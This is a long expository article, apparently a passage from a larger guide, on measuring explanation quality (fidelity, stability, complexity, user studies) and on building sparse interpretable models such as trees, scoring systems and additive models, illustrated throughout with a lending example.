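| Refused | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

The lender could truthfully advertise 94% fidelity, but hardly anyone asks why they got a loan. The 100 applicants who were refused need an explanation, and the surrogate reproduces the decision for only half of them. It would have approved the other 50, so it contains no reason for their refusal.

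The 94% is also less impressive than it looks, because a surrogate that approved everybody would score 90%. A lender should therefore report fidelity separately for each outcome and for different groups of people, next to the scores of that baseline. Subhash and colleagues use "homogeneity" to describe whether a property such as fidelity has the same value across groups, and they connect it to fairness. If the lender's explanations are 95% faithful for employees and 70% faithful for the self-employed, self-employed applicants are more likely to receive false reasons.

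Some explanations, such as a list of the three inputs that mattered most, don't make predictions that can be compared directly with the model's output. The usual test keeps those three inputs, replaces all the others with neutral values such as averages, and runs the model again. If the output barely changes, the list was probably right. But replacing values can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years in the same job, and nobody knows whether the model behaves normally on them.

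Subhash and colleagues describe fidelity as capturing how the model reaches its decisions, which requires more than matching its answers. In the earlier example of late fees and missed payments, a surrogate that penalised the wrong one would still score 100% if fidelity were measured by agreement on past applicants.

### Stability and effective complexity

Suppose two applicants differ only in that one earns £40,000 and the other £40,100. The lender refuses both, and blames missed payments in one letter and a short time in the job in the other. Each letter might be defensible, but anyone who saw both would stop believing them. Stability, which many papers call robustness, measures how much an explanation changes when the case barely does. A common procedure is to take a case, generate many slightly altered copies, explain each copy, and record the largest difference from the original explanation:

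instability = the largest distance between E(x) and E(x′), for all x′ within a distance r of x

E(x) is the explanation for case x, written as a list of numbers such as the weight given to each input. The result depends on r, the distance measure, and the formula. Nofshin and colleagues cite a count of more than 23 formulas for robustness alone. Calling explanations "stable" therefore means little without specifying the formula and the value of r.

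Some instability comes from the model. If the lender's model treats people just above £40,000 differently from those just below, a faithful explanation has to change there too. Subhash and colleagues note that explanations can also change faster than the model they describe, and in that case the instability comes from the explanation method. A lender could easily fake stability by sending every applicant the same letter, so evaluators should always consider stability alongside fidelity.

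Explanations may also change when the case stays the same. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, suggest checking whether different models trained on the same data give consistent explanations for the same case. A lender that retrains its model every month should run this check, because otherwise an applicant could get different reasons in March and April even though her file has not changed.

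Effective complexity combines a count with fidelity. It is the size of the smallest explanation that keeps fidelity above a chosen floor:

effective complexity = the smallest size(E) for which fidelity(E) ≥ floor

The first section described two summaries of the lender's neural network, one with 5 rules and 90% agreement and one with 40 rules and 98% agreement. If these were the only summaries available, the network's effective complexity would be 5 rules when at least 90% agreement is required and 40 rules when at least 95% is required. Giving the number of rules together with the required agreement is more informative than giving either alone, because it shows how much someone has to read for a given level of accuracy.

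Effective complexity depends heavily on the choice of floor. For the model that approves 900 people out of 1,000, "everyone is approved" meets a floor of 90% without any rules, so the effective complexity is zero. A floor of 90% on refusals would prevent this. People can also rarely check every smaller explanation, so they usually report the smallest one they found, and the true minimum may be lower.

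Porcedda gives a small example of the same idea with a model that identifies species of iris from four measurements of the flower. He kept the most important measurements and replaced the rest with values from random training examples. With only two of the four, the model was still 95% accurate. (This floor is on accuracy instead of fidelity, so it would be a poor choice for explaining a model's mistakes.)

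### Putting everything into one number

With so many measures, it is tempting to combine them. Porcedda does this by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1:

explainability = interpretability × completeness × understandability

His terms differ from the ones used here. "Interpretability" is 1 for a model whose workings are open, and for a black box it depends on how well a simpler model imitates it. "Completeness" is how closely the explanation follows that simpler model. "Understandability" falls as the explanation's complexity, *c*, grows relative to the complexity that the reader can tolerate, *t*. One of his two formulas for it is

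understandability = exp(−(*c* ÷ 3*t*)²)

which gives about 0.9 when the explanation is exactly as complex as the reader can tolerate.

Multiplying has one advantage over averaging. A score of zero on any part makes the whole score zero, so a perfectly faithful explanation that nobody can read gets no credit. But the product hides which part is weak. Suppose one lender's explanation is easy to read (0.9) and complete (1), but the simple model behind it imitates the real one poorly (0.5). Another lender's explanation is hard to read (0.5) but complete (1), and its simple model is a good imitation (0.9). Both score 0.45. An auditor with enough time could work with the second explanation, but extra time would not help with the first, because it is often wrong.

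The product also doesn't show which applicants get the bad explanations. For the surrogate in the worked example, with completeness of 1 and understandability of 0.9, the index is 0.94 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.85 across all applicants, but 0.50 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the refused applicants.

A more serious problem is that nobody measured the reader's tolerance. Porcedda says plainly that he did not estimate it, and plots the index for a range of values instead. The rules for his iris model have an average complexity of 3, and he sets interpretability and completeness to 1, so the whole index rests on *t*:

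| Reader's tolerance (*t*) | Explainability index |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.97 |

The same model with the same rules can be rated either barely explainable or almost perfectly explainable. Setting completeness to 1 is also generous, because the rules come from a method that uses boxes to approximate the model's boundary between species. One would want to check how often the rules and the model disagree.

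Porcedda then gives a rule for combining several explanations of one system. If two explanations score *a* and *b*, their total is *a* + *b* − *ab*, so adding an explanation can never lower the score. Ten explanations that score only 0.2 each would reach a total of 0.89. But a person who receives ten poor explanations is likely to be worse off than someone who receives one good one, and Porcedda suggests that future work should limit the number of explanations.

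Sokol and Flach propose that every explanation method come with a fact sheet instead of a single number. The sheet describes what kinds of model and data the method works with, how people are meant to use it, how usable its explanations are, what security and privacy risks it creates, and how its developers tested it. Two methods may be impossible to rank this way, which is appropriate if one is more faithful and the other easier to read. But the fact sheet is long, and a lender would have to pick out the few lines that matter for its purpose.

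### Whether people can predict the model and spot its mistakes

People who understand how a model works should be able to predict what it will do, and a test of this ability is called forward simulation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used it in a series of experiments on New York apartment prices. The experiments are from 2018, but few later studies isolate the effect of transparency as cleanly.

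The researchers recruited 1,250 participants online for the first experiment. Some saw a linear model that used two features (floor area and number of bathrooms), and others saw one that used eight. Half of the participants shown each model could see its weights and half could not, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each. For the ordinary apartments, all four versions of the model gave the same predictions, so any difference between the first four groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

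For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. This produced three measures:

- simulation error: the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's guess at it
- deviation: the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's own estimate of the price
- prediction error: the gap between the real price and the participant's own estimate.

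Suppose a participant expects the model to predict $1.0 million and it predicts $1.2 million. Her own final estimate is $1.1 million, and the apartment sold for $1.3 million. Her simulation error is $200,000, her deviation is $100,000 and her prediction error is $200,000.

People who could see the two-feature model had the lowest simulation error, by about 12 times the standard error of the difference, as supporters of smaller, more open models would expect. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight features. In all groups, people would have estimated ordinary apartments more accurately on average by copying the model.

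The last apartments tested whether participants could catch a mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected the overpricing less than those who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices closer to the US median, gave the same result.

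Two further experiments looked for the cause. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the visible weights disappeared. This experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and ends at $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, the disadvantage came back, but a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual largely removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. That explanation fits the results well, although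 the researchers did not measure attention directly.

The gap between feature counts and people's performance is widest for the visible eight-feature model. Eight weights are very few for machine learning, so the model would rate as highly interpretable by any count. In the first two experiments, the people who saw it did worst of the four groups at predicting the model, following it and estimating prices. They were worse at predicting the model than people who saw it as a black box. The researchers had not planned to test for this pattern and noticed it afterwards. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* found that the number of features had no effect on picking the more accurate model, but that the simplest type of explanation performed best. Simplicity can therefore help, but the number of features may be the wrong way to measure it.

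Transparency was still useful to the researchers, who knew that the model would overprice an apartment with too many bathrooms because they could read its weights. They had time to study the model before the test, whereas the participants had to judge one apartment after another. The participants were also laypeople working with a single unfamiliar model. A loan officer who uses the same eight weights every day might learn to read them well.

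### How much information people want

Some experiments measure trust or preference instead of understanding. In 2016, Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?*, compared three amounts of explanation in an online course where students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh or lenient graders. He randomly assigned 103 students to see only their grade, their grade with a paragraph on how the algorithm had adjusted it, or both of these plus the original grades and the adjustments. He then combined four questions on understanding, fairness, accuracy and trust into a score from 0 to 6:

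| What students saw | Average trust if the grade was lower than expected | Average trust if it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among students who saw only the grade, disappointed students trusted the system less than satisfied ones, by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01). There was no such gap among students who also read about the procedure, but among those who read about the procedure and saw the original grades, it was about as large (d = 1.08). Kizilcec concluded that designers should give neither too little information nor too much.

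The experiment is a weak basis for a general rule. Each condition had 30 to 39 students, and the gap closed partly because satisfied students who read about the procedure reported less trust than those who saw only a grade. The fullest explanation also added a different kind of information. It showed disappointed students exactly what their classmates had thought of their essays, which might have annoyed them however short the explanation was. Greater trust is also an improvement only if the system deserves it.

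How much explanation people want also depends on the task. In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) asked 40 cost experts at a German car manufacturer to consider 16 versions of a task from their own work, estimating how much a design change will add to the cost of a car. For each version, the experts rated the importance of explainability against accuracy on a scale from 1 (accuracy matters most) to 10 (explainability matters most) and chose one of three models for the task.

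The average rating was 5.68, very close to the middle of the scale. It was about 0.9 points higher when the car was 20% over its target cost than when it was 5% over, and about 0.9 points higher early in development than late. High uncertainty about the project added about 0.4 points. Whether the car had a predecessor made no clear difference, though Hammann and Wouters had expected it to. They interpret the results to mean that uncertain tasks make people want to question a model, which requires an explanation. The experts picked the most accurate and least explainable model in only 26% of cases.

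These results show only what the experts said they would prefer. Hammann and Wouters didn't test whether the experts understood the simpler models better or would have estimated costs better with them. The five factors together also explained only about 12% of the variation in ratings. The study is good evidence that a single level of explainability won't suit every task in a company, but it gives only weak support for choosing a particular level for a given task.

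### Whether explanations improve decisions

The most demanding test is whether people make better decisions with an explanation than without one. The comparison group matters enormously here. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of tasks with right and wrong answers:

| People with an AI's answer and an explanation, compared with | Participants | Average gain in standard deviations (95% interval) |
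|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| People with the AI's answer alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Most of the benefit came from the system's answer rather than its explanation. If performance follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.09 means that a random person with the explanation outperforms a random person without it about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if the explanation had no effect. The true gain may be smaller, because it was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies that Haag judged to have a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

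Haag left out studies in which people predict the model's output, so the analysis doesn't show whether explanations help people understand a model. They may do so, but understanding a model may rarely help anyone decide when to overrule it. The apartment experiments give some support to this, since the people best at predicting the model were no better at using it.

Experiments from this year suggest one reason the gains are so small. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a difficult task on which people were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% when an explanation was added. Their confidence rose during the experiment even though the explanation had not made them more accurate. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done far better by always accepting its answer. The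 reported statistics imply a sample of only about 27, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI more when a language model explained its predictions, but their decisions did not become meaningfully more accurate. Much of the extra reliance came in cases where the AI was wrong. An invented example shows how reliance can go up while accuracy stays put. Suppose loan officers review 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

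| | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 | 76 |
| With an explanation | 68 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80 | 76 |

The officers make four more correct decisions where the AI is right and four fewer where it is wrong. A lender should count these cases separately, because a good explanation makes people follow more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones. If it measured only how often its staff followed the system, it would wrongly conclude that the explanations were working.

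*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in tutoring, concludes that explanations can improve performance under certain conditions, particularly for novices. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) plausibly argues that an explanation can improve a decision only if it contains relevant information the person didn't already have. The paper reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to detect deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably helped. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations gave them almost no useful information that they couldn't see for themselves.

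This suggests running a small trial before the full one, in which a few loan officers work without explanations and the lender notes where they go wrong. If the officers already take missed payments into account, an explanation that highlights those payments is unlikely to change their decisions. Mentioning the dates might change them if the officers keep overlooking how recent the payments were.

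### Matching the measure to the purpose

Nofshin and colleagues tested whether different tasks call for different properties in an explanation, first with simulated users and then with real people. Fidelity mattered when people had to predict what the AI would decide or check whether it had used a forbidden feature such as gender. Stability mattered when they had to answer "what if" questions about a changed input. The value of a short explanation depended on how much mental effort people could put in. These results cover three tasks and one form of explanation, a list of weights for the inputs, but they fit the idea that no measure is best for every task.

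For a lender, the choice might look like this:

| Purpose | Most useful measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two versions of the same kind of model | A count in stated units | A smaller model may be no easier to use |
| Writing to refused applicants | Fidelity on refusals, then stability | A high overall figure can hide failures on refusals |
| Checking for a forbidden feature | Fidelity, with an explanation that leaves nothing out | A short list may omit the feature |
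| Letting staff anticipate the system | Simulation error | People may predict a model well and still miss its mistakes |
| Helping staff catch errors | Corrections on cases with known errors | Ordinary cases contain too few errors to test this |
| Improving decisions | Accuracy compared with the AI's answer alone | A comparison with unaided staff credits the explanation with the benefit of the answer |
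| Gaining acceptance | Ratings of trust or preference | People may trust a system that is wrong |

The table leaves out applicants' understanding, which is the hardest for a lender to measure because its staff can't stand in for them. The lender could reasonably test it by showing a refusal letter to people like its applicants, asking which entry they would dispute or which of several changes would have led to approval, and checking their answers against the model. Asking whether they found the letter clear is easier but less reliable.

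Tests on people also need enough participants to detect small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as the 0.09 in Haag's analysis, a lender would need about 1,900 people in each group. Few lenders could recruit 3,800 loan officers. With 100 in each group, a lender could reliably detect only gains of about 0.4 or more. A small trial can still show that an explanation is seriously confusing, but finding no difference does not show that the explanation is harmless.

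## Building a simpler model by limiting its complexity

A training algorithm that only minimizes errors will often produce a model too large for anyone to read. It keeps adding leaves to a tree, or features to a formula, as long as each addition makes the model fit the past data a little better. To get a readable model, the designer has to limit its size during training, either by penalizing larger models or by setting a maximum size.

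### Penalties and caps

Both methods start from a loss, a number that measures how badly a model fits the data, such as the share of cases it gets wrong. With a penalty, the algorithm looks for the model with the lowest total of

loss + λ × complexity

where complexity is a count such as leaves or nonzero weights, and λ (lambda) is a number the designer picks. With a cap, it looks for the lowest loss among models no larger than a stated size. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, write the general problem with a penalty but switch to a cap when they want to study models of a given size.

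Suppose a lender has found the best trees with 3, 5 and 12 leaves, and compares their totals under three penalties per leaf:

| Tree | Error | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.005 | Total at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 leaves | 22% | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.223 |
| 5 leaves | 20.5% | 0.255 | 0.230 | 0.210 |
| 12 leaves | 19.5% | 0.315 | 0.255 | 0.207 |

A penalty of 0.01 selects the tree with 3 leaves, 0.005 selects the tree with 5, and 0.001 selects the tree with 12. At 0.01, each extra leaf has to prevent at least 10 errors per 1,000 applicants. Going from 3 leaves to 5 prevents 15 errors, or 7.5 per leaf, which is too few at 0.01 but enough at 0.005. The next seven leaves prevent only 10 more errors, or about 1.4 per leaf. Any penalty between about 0.0014 and 0.0075 therefore gives the same 5-leaf tree, so the lender doesn't need to set it very precisely.

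A cap is easier to write into a policy, since people can understand "no more than eight leaves" without knowing what λ is. It can also select models that no penalty would. Suppose there is also a tree with 8 leaves and an error of 20.3%. Going from 5 leaves to 8 prevents 2 errors per 1,000, and going from 8 to 12 prevents another 8. Any penalty low enough to justify the first three extra leaves also justifies the next four, so as λ falls, the selected tree jumps from 5 leaves to 12. A lender whose staff can handle 8 leaves but not 12 would need a cap to get the 8-leaf tree.

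These are errors on the training data, where the best larger tree can never do worse than the best smaller one. The larger tree may well do worse on new applicants, so designers usually set λ or the cap by training a tree with each of several values and comparing the trees on data they kept out of training. This finds the most accurate setting, but the resulting tree may still be too complex for the people who have to read it.

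### Trees and rule lists

The classic tree algorithms, such as CART and C4.5, choose one question at a time from the top down and then prune branches that contribute little. This is fast but can miss a small, accurate tree, because some questions may be useful only in combination. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, describes an alternative called GOSDT in its slides *An accuracy-interpretability tradeoff?*. GOSDT minimises the error plus a penalty for each leaf over all possible trees, and it can certify that no tree of that size fits the training data better.

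Checking every tree would take far too long, so GOSDT uses branch and bound, which rules out large groups of trees at once. In the example above, the best total at a penalty of 0.005 was 0.230. Any tree with 46 or more leaves would have a total penalty of at least 0.230, so it couldn't beat that total even if it never made a mistake. The algorithm can discard all such trees without building them, and it uses similar arguments about errors to rule out many smaller ones.

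A rule list is a series of if-then rules that people read from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. The lender's might look like this:

1. If the applicant missed more than two payments in the past two years, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if her income is above £40,000, approve.
3. Otherwise, if she has been in her job for at least three years, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

Each rule depends on the ones above it. Someone who saw only the second rule would wrongly conclude that everyone earning £50,000 gets a loan. To explain a decision under the tenth rule of a list, staff would also have to say why the first nine didn't apply, so a long list is harder to use than you would expect from its short lines. CORELS, an algorithm that the appliedAI Institute also describes, adds a penalty for each rule and searches for the best list by branch and bound. It picks from candidate rules that another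 program has already extracted, and it can handle only roughly 30 features.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system adds up whole-number points and compares the total with a threshold, as the lender's three-parameter score does. SLIM, a method for building such systems, minimises the number of errors plus a penalty for each nonzero coefficient, where a coefficient is the number of points that a feature adds or subtracts. Langlade and colleagues restricted each coefficient to 0 or plus or minus 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50. A related method, RiskSLIM, produces scores that users can convert into probabilities.

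Rounding the weights of an ordinary linear model can change its decisions, because rounding errors can add up. An applicant with three features weighted 1.4 each scores 4.2 and passes a threshold of 4. After rounding, the same applicant scores 3 and fails. SLIM avoids this by searching only among whole-number weights. This search is computationally demanding, so Langlade and colleagues trained on samples of only 500 cases to let a general-purpose solver find provably optimal answers in reasonable time.

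One of their scoring systems predicts whether credit card customers in Taiwan will default:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Delay in one recent payment | 5 |
| Delay in a second recent payment | 5 |
| Delay in an earlier payment | 2 |
| University education | 2 |
| High amount in one past payment | 2 |
| Female | 2 |
| Starting score | −10 |

The system predicts a default if the total is above 0. A man whose only points come from the two recent delays scores 5 + 5 − 10 = 0, so the system predicts that he will pay. A woman with the same record scores 2, so it predicts that she will default. The system was right about 80% of the time on new customers. A bank could not detect the problem from that figure, but anyone who reads the table can find it in a minute.

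### Additive models and pairwise terms

An additive model replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

score = *b* + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(years in job) + *f*₃(missed payments)

where *b* is a constant. The income curve could rise steeply up to £40,000 and then level off, which a single weight can't express. The lender can plot each curve separately and read an applicant's points off it. But a missed payment then has to cost everyone the same number of points, whether they earn £20,000 or £200,000. To let the cost vary with income, the lender adds a pairwise term, *f*₁₃(income, missed payments), and plots it as a coloured map.

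The number of possible pairs grows quickly. There are 28 with 8 features and 190 with 20, so the designer has to decide how many to include. How much they help depends on the data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared versions of the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used additive model, with and without pairs. He also tested his own model, BAM, which has 15 components. Each covers at most two features and has the shape of a single smooth hill or dip:

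| Model | Bicycle rentals (error, lower is better) | House prices (error, lower is better) | High earners (AUC, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM without pairs | 99.8 | 0.550 | 0.928 |
| EBM with pairs | 49.4 | 0.462 | 0.929 |
| BAM | 66.0 | 0.589 | 0.912 |

(AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random high earner above a random person who isn't one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

Pairs halved the error for bicycle rentals, presumably because the effect of, say, the hour depends on whether it is a working day. For high earners they added almost nothing, so a designer could leave them out. Koike developed BAM because he found the maps in existing models too irregular for anyone to check against what they know about the subject. His simpler shapes kept about two-thirds of the improvement on bicycle rentals, but did slightly worse than plain curves on the other two tasks. His evaluation covers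 accuracy, plots and the number of components, but not whether readers understand the simpler maps better.

The curves can also be made simpler. For classification, *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) replaces the curve for each numerical feature with at most two cut-offs. In data on liver patients, one resulting rule was a bilirubin level of at least 5.94 mg/dL, which a doctor can remember more easily than a curve. Of the patients who met this rule, 58.1% had the most advanced stage of disease, compared with 35.0% of all patients.

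On a German credit dataset, this model had an AUC of 0.775, compared with 0.792 for an EBM with full curves. When Zhao and Welsch fed the same cut-offs into a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the AUC rose to 0.807. They point out that the resulting model is no longer additive. The cut-offs are still readable, but nobody could follow how the forest combines them.

### Settings in recent neural models

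Some recent neural networks have a setting that makes them gradually simpler. The setting controls something different in each of the following examples, so they show different things about what a model loses when it is made more readable.

*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) introduces a model of the same name that can move between a flexible network and a purely additive model. Each feature has several small networks, called experts, and each expert assigns points to that feature's value. Another component uses all the features to set each expert's weight. The training penalty is λ times the average squared gap between each expert's output and the mean output of the experts for that feature.

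Suppose one expert subtracts 3 points for a missed payment and another subtracts 1. For an applicant on a low income, the model might weight them 75% and 25%, which gives −2.5. For an applicant on a high income, it might reverse the weights, which gives −1.5. Each expert is 1 point from their mean of −2, so the penalty for this feature is λ × 1. If λ is very large, training pushes both experts to about −2, and a missed payment then lowers every applicant's score by about 2 points, whatever the weights.

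Xiong and colleagues measure additivity as the share of the variation in a feature's contribution that its own value accounts for, averaged over the features. A purely additive model scores 1. On data about California house prices, they found:

| λ | Additivity | Prediction error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.01 | 0.537 | 0.450 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
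| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

Raising λ to 1 adds almost no error, but it doesn't make the model much more additive either. Most of the gain in additivity comes between 1 and 100, where the error rises by about 27%. Xiong and colleagues used 0.1 in their main experiments. As they say, explaining the model takes only one plot per feature, but at 0.1 each plot shows a band instead of a line. A reader can see that a given longitude adds somewhere between two amounts to the price, but not where in the band a particular house falls, because that depends on all its other features.

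*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) limits how many past cases a prediction rests on. It starts from a large network, trained mostly on artificial tables, that can make predictions for a new table without further training. The network's last layer normally turns its calculations into an answer in a way nobody can follow. The paper's version, KernelICL, instead finds the most similar past cases and averages their outcomes. If four of the five most similar borrowers repaid, it predicts that the applicant will repay, and the lender can look up all five.

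Across 55 datasets, the setting affected accuracy as follows:

| Final step | Average accuracy | Share of past cases used |
|---|---|---|
| 5 similar cases | 81.28% | 0.28% |
| Number of cases tuned for accuracy | 82.79% | 11.89% |
| Unreadable final layer | 82.91% | Not applicable |

Miftachov and colleagues conclude that the readable final step reduces accuracy only negligibly, which is true of the tuned version. But 11.89% of a table with 10,000 past cases is 1,189 cases, and no loan officer will read that many to check one decision. They acknowledge this problem and let users choose a smaller number. With 5 cases, which someone could read, accuracy is about 1.6 points lower than with the unreadable layer. A lender should use that figure, though the trade-off may still be worthwhile.

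Mesomorphic networks show that a model can look readable while its explanations are false. In these models, a neural network generates a new linear formula for each case, with a weight for every feature. In *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) found that these weights often don't explain the prediction exactly, although they seem to because the formula produces it.

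If an outcome always equals the first feature plus three times the second, a case with values 2 and 4 has an outcome of 2 + 12 = 14. The network could produce a formula with the true weights, 1 and 3. It could also use 7 and 0, since 7 × 2 is also 14. The prediction would be perfect, but anyone who read the formula would think the second feature didn't matter.

The original design also penalised the total size of the weights, which was meant to keep formulas short. According to Hammer and colleagues, this penalty makes matters worse. In this example, it would favour weights of 0 and 3.5 over the true weights, because they total 3.5 rather than 4. Those weights also give 14 and are just as misleading as 7 and 0, which the penalty wouldn't favour because they total 7.

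The solution is to add a fidelity penalty, whose strength is set by a number called γ (gamma). The penalty applies the formula for one case to nearby cases and grows with any difference from the network's own predictions. For example, if the second value rises from 4 to 5, the outcome becomes 17, but the formula with weights 7 and 0 still gives 14. Its penalty is 3² = 9, while the penalty for the true weights is zero.

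In a simulation where the true effects on one case were 0.667 and 0.905, adding this penalty changed the network's weights from about −0.005 and 0.009 to 0.656 and 0.913. The prediction error barely changed, from 0.0115 to 0.0118. Across seven real datasets, the average AUC rose from 0.808 to 0.818, but the AUC fell on two of them, including a credit risk dataset (from 0.794 to 0.784). Very large values of γ reduced accuracy.

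Even when its weights are accurate, a mesomorphic network explains only one decision at a time. It applies a different formula to each applicant, so an auditor has no single formula to read.

### Rules for some cases and a complex model for the rest

Instead of simplifying the whole model, a designer can build a hybrid, in which rules decide some cases and a complex model the rest. If the rules decide 70% of applications with 90% accuracy and the complex model decides 30% with 85% accuracy, the overall accuracy is

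0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 85% = 88.5%

The complex model's figure may be lower than the rules' only because it gets the harder cases. To measure how much accuracy the lender loses by using the rules, it has to test the complex model on the cases the rules decided. If the complex model would have been right on 91% of them, it would have scored 89.2% overall by itself, so the lender has given up 0.7 points of accuracy in exchange for an exact, readable reason in 70% of cases.

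The lender can adjust the share of cases that the rules decide. Suppose that the rules would be right on 80% of the next fifth of applications and the complex model on 86%, and that for the hardest tenth the figures are 70% and 83%. Overall accuracy then changes like this:

| Share decided by rules | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89.2% |
| 70% | 88.5% |
| 90% | 87.3% |
| 100% | 86.0% |

Each further extension of the rules' coverage reduces accuracy by more per added case, because the rules fit the added cases less well. The designer can control this trade-off during training by adding a reward for coverage to the usual penalty for size.

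Average coverage also doesn't show which applicants get explanations. Short rules tend to cover typical applicants, so the complex model is more likely to decide applications from people with unusual jobs or thin credit records. If most refusals are in that group, the rules might explain very few of them, so the lender should report coverage separately for refusals, as with fidelity.

### How small models fail

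A short model doesn't help if its features mean nothing to the reader. In a card fraud dataset that Xiong and colleagues use, 28 of the 30 features are principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the original variables. An additive model can show the effect of the fourteenth component as a curve, but a fraud investigator couldn't say what that component measures. KernelICL has a similar weakness. Its users can see which five past cases a prediction rests on but not why the network treats them as similar, because it compares cases using 512 numbers that it has learned to calculate.

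Miftachov and colleagues examined the cases that KernelICL selected in diabetes data. These were much closer to the patient in blood glucose and body mass index than the cases an ordinary similarity search found, which makes medical sense. They were less close in insulin level and skin thickness. This is reassuring about one dataset, but a user would have to repeat the check for every new one.

Features that move together can make an additive model's plots misleading. In the earlier example, where late fees always matched missed payments, any of these models would give every past applicant the same score:

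| Points per missed payment | Points per late fee | Total for one of each | Total if the bank waived the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| −6 | +3 | −3 | −6 |

In the last row, the plot for late fees slopes upwards, as though paying more of them made someone a safer borrower. A penalty on the number of features would eliminate that row but would choose between the other two arbitrarily, and readers might conclude that the missing feature is irrelevant. Real features are rarely identical, but strongly correlated ones cause the same problem to a lesser degree. Accuracy tests on similar data won't detect it. Xiong and colleagues found that their model's error hardly changed when they made two simulated features more correlated, which is reassuring about its predictions but doesn't show whether its plots are reliable. A lender can look for strongly correlated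 features before training and either drop one or interpret their plots together.

Decision trees can also be unstable. Suppose that among 1,000 past applicants, the best tree that starts with missed payments makes 205 errors and the best one that starts with income makes 206. If the lender deletes the records of two people whom only the income tree got wrong, the income tree becomes the better one, with 204 errors to 205, and most of the questions below the first may change too. An exact search doesn't prevent this, since the two trees are almost equally good. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents a method that lists every nearly optimal small tree, so designers can choose among them on other grounds. Without such a list, a lender can retrain the tree on several random samples of its data and see whether the main questions stay the same. If they don't,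 the lender shouldn't treat the order of the questions as a fact about borrowers.

Limits on size can also harm minorities, because with a penalty per leaf, the algorithm keeps a leaf only if it prevents enough errors overall. If 5% of applicants are self-employed and one extra question would cut the error rate among them from 30% to 20%, the question reduces the overall error by 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the algorithm leaves it out. If half of all applicants were self-employed, the same question would reduce the overall error by 0.05 and the algorithm would keep it.

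Langlade and colleagues studied a different kind of harm by measuring how far a size limit forces a model to treat groups differently. They fixed a maximum number of nonzero coefficients and a minimum accuracy, then searched for the scoring systems that most favoured each group. Their main measure was statistical parity, the difference between two groups in how often the model predicts a given outcome. They set the minimum accuracy a fixed fraction of the way from the best model's accuracy to that of a trivial model that always predicts the more common outcome. If those two models had error rates of 20% and 30%, a fraction of 20% would allow error rates of up to 22%.

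With that margin, every scoring system with fewer than 20 nonzero coefficients predicted a high income more often for men than for women in US census data. In data on US defendants, systems with only 5 nonzero coefficients predicted reoffending more often for African Americans than for other people, by at least 18.7 percentage points. The result depended on the measure of fairness. When Langlade and colleagues compared only people in the census data who actually had high incomes, even small systems could favour women.

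They also conclude from the credit card data that a system with at most 9 coefficients and a margin of 10% will inevitably predict default more often for women. This is too strong. Over five training samples, the most favourable gap for women averaged only 0.9 percentage points against them, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points. The solver can prove what is possible for each sample of 500 people, but the answer varied a lot between samples.

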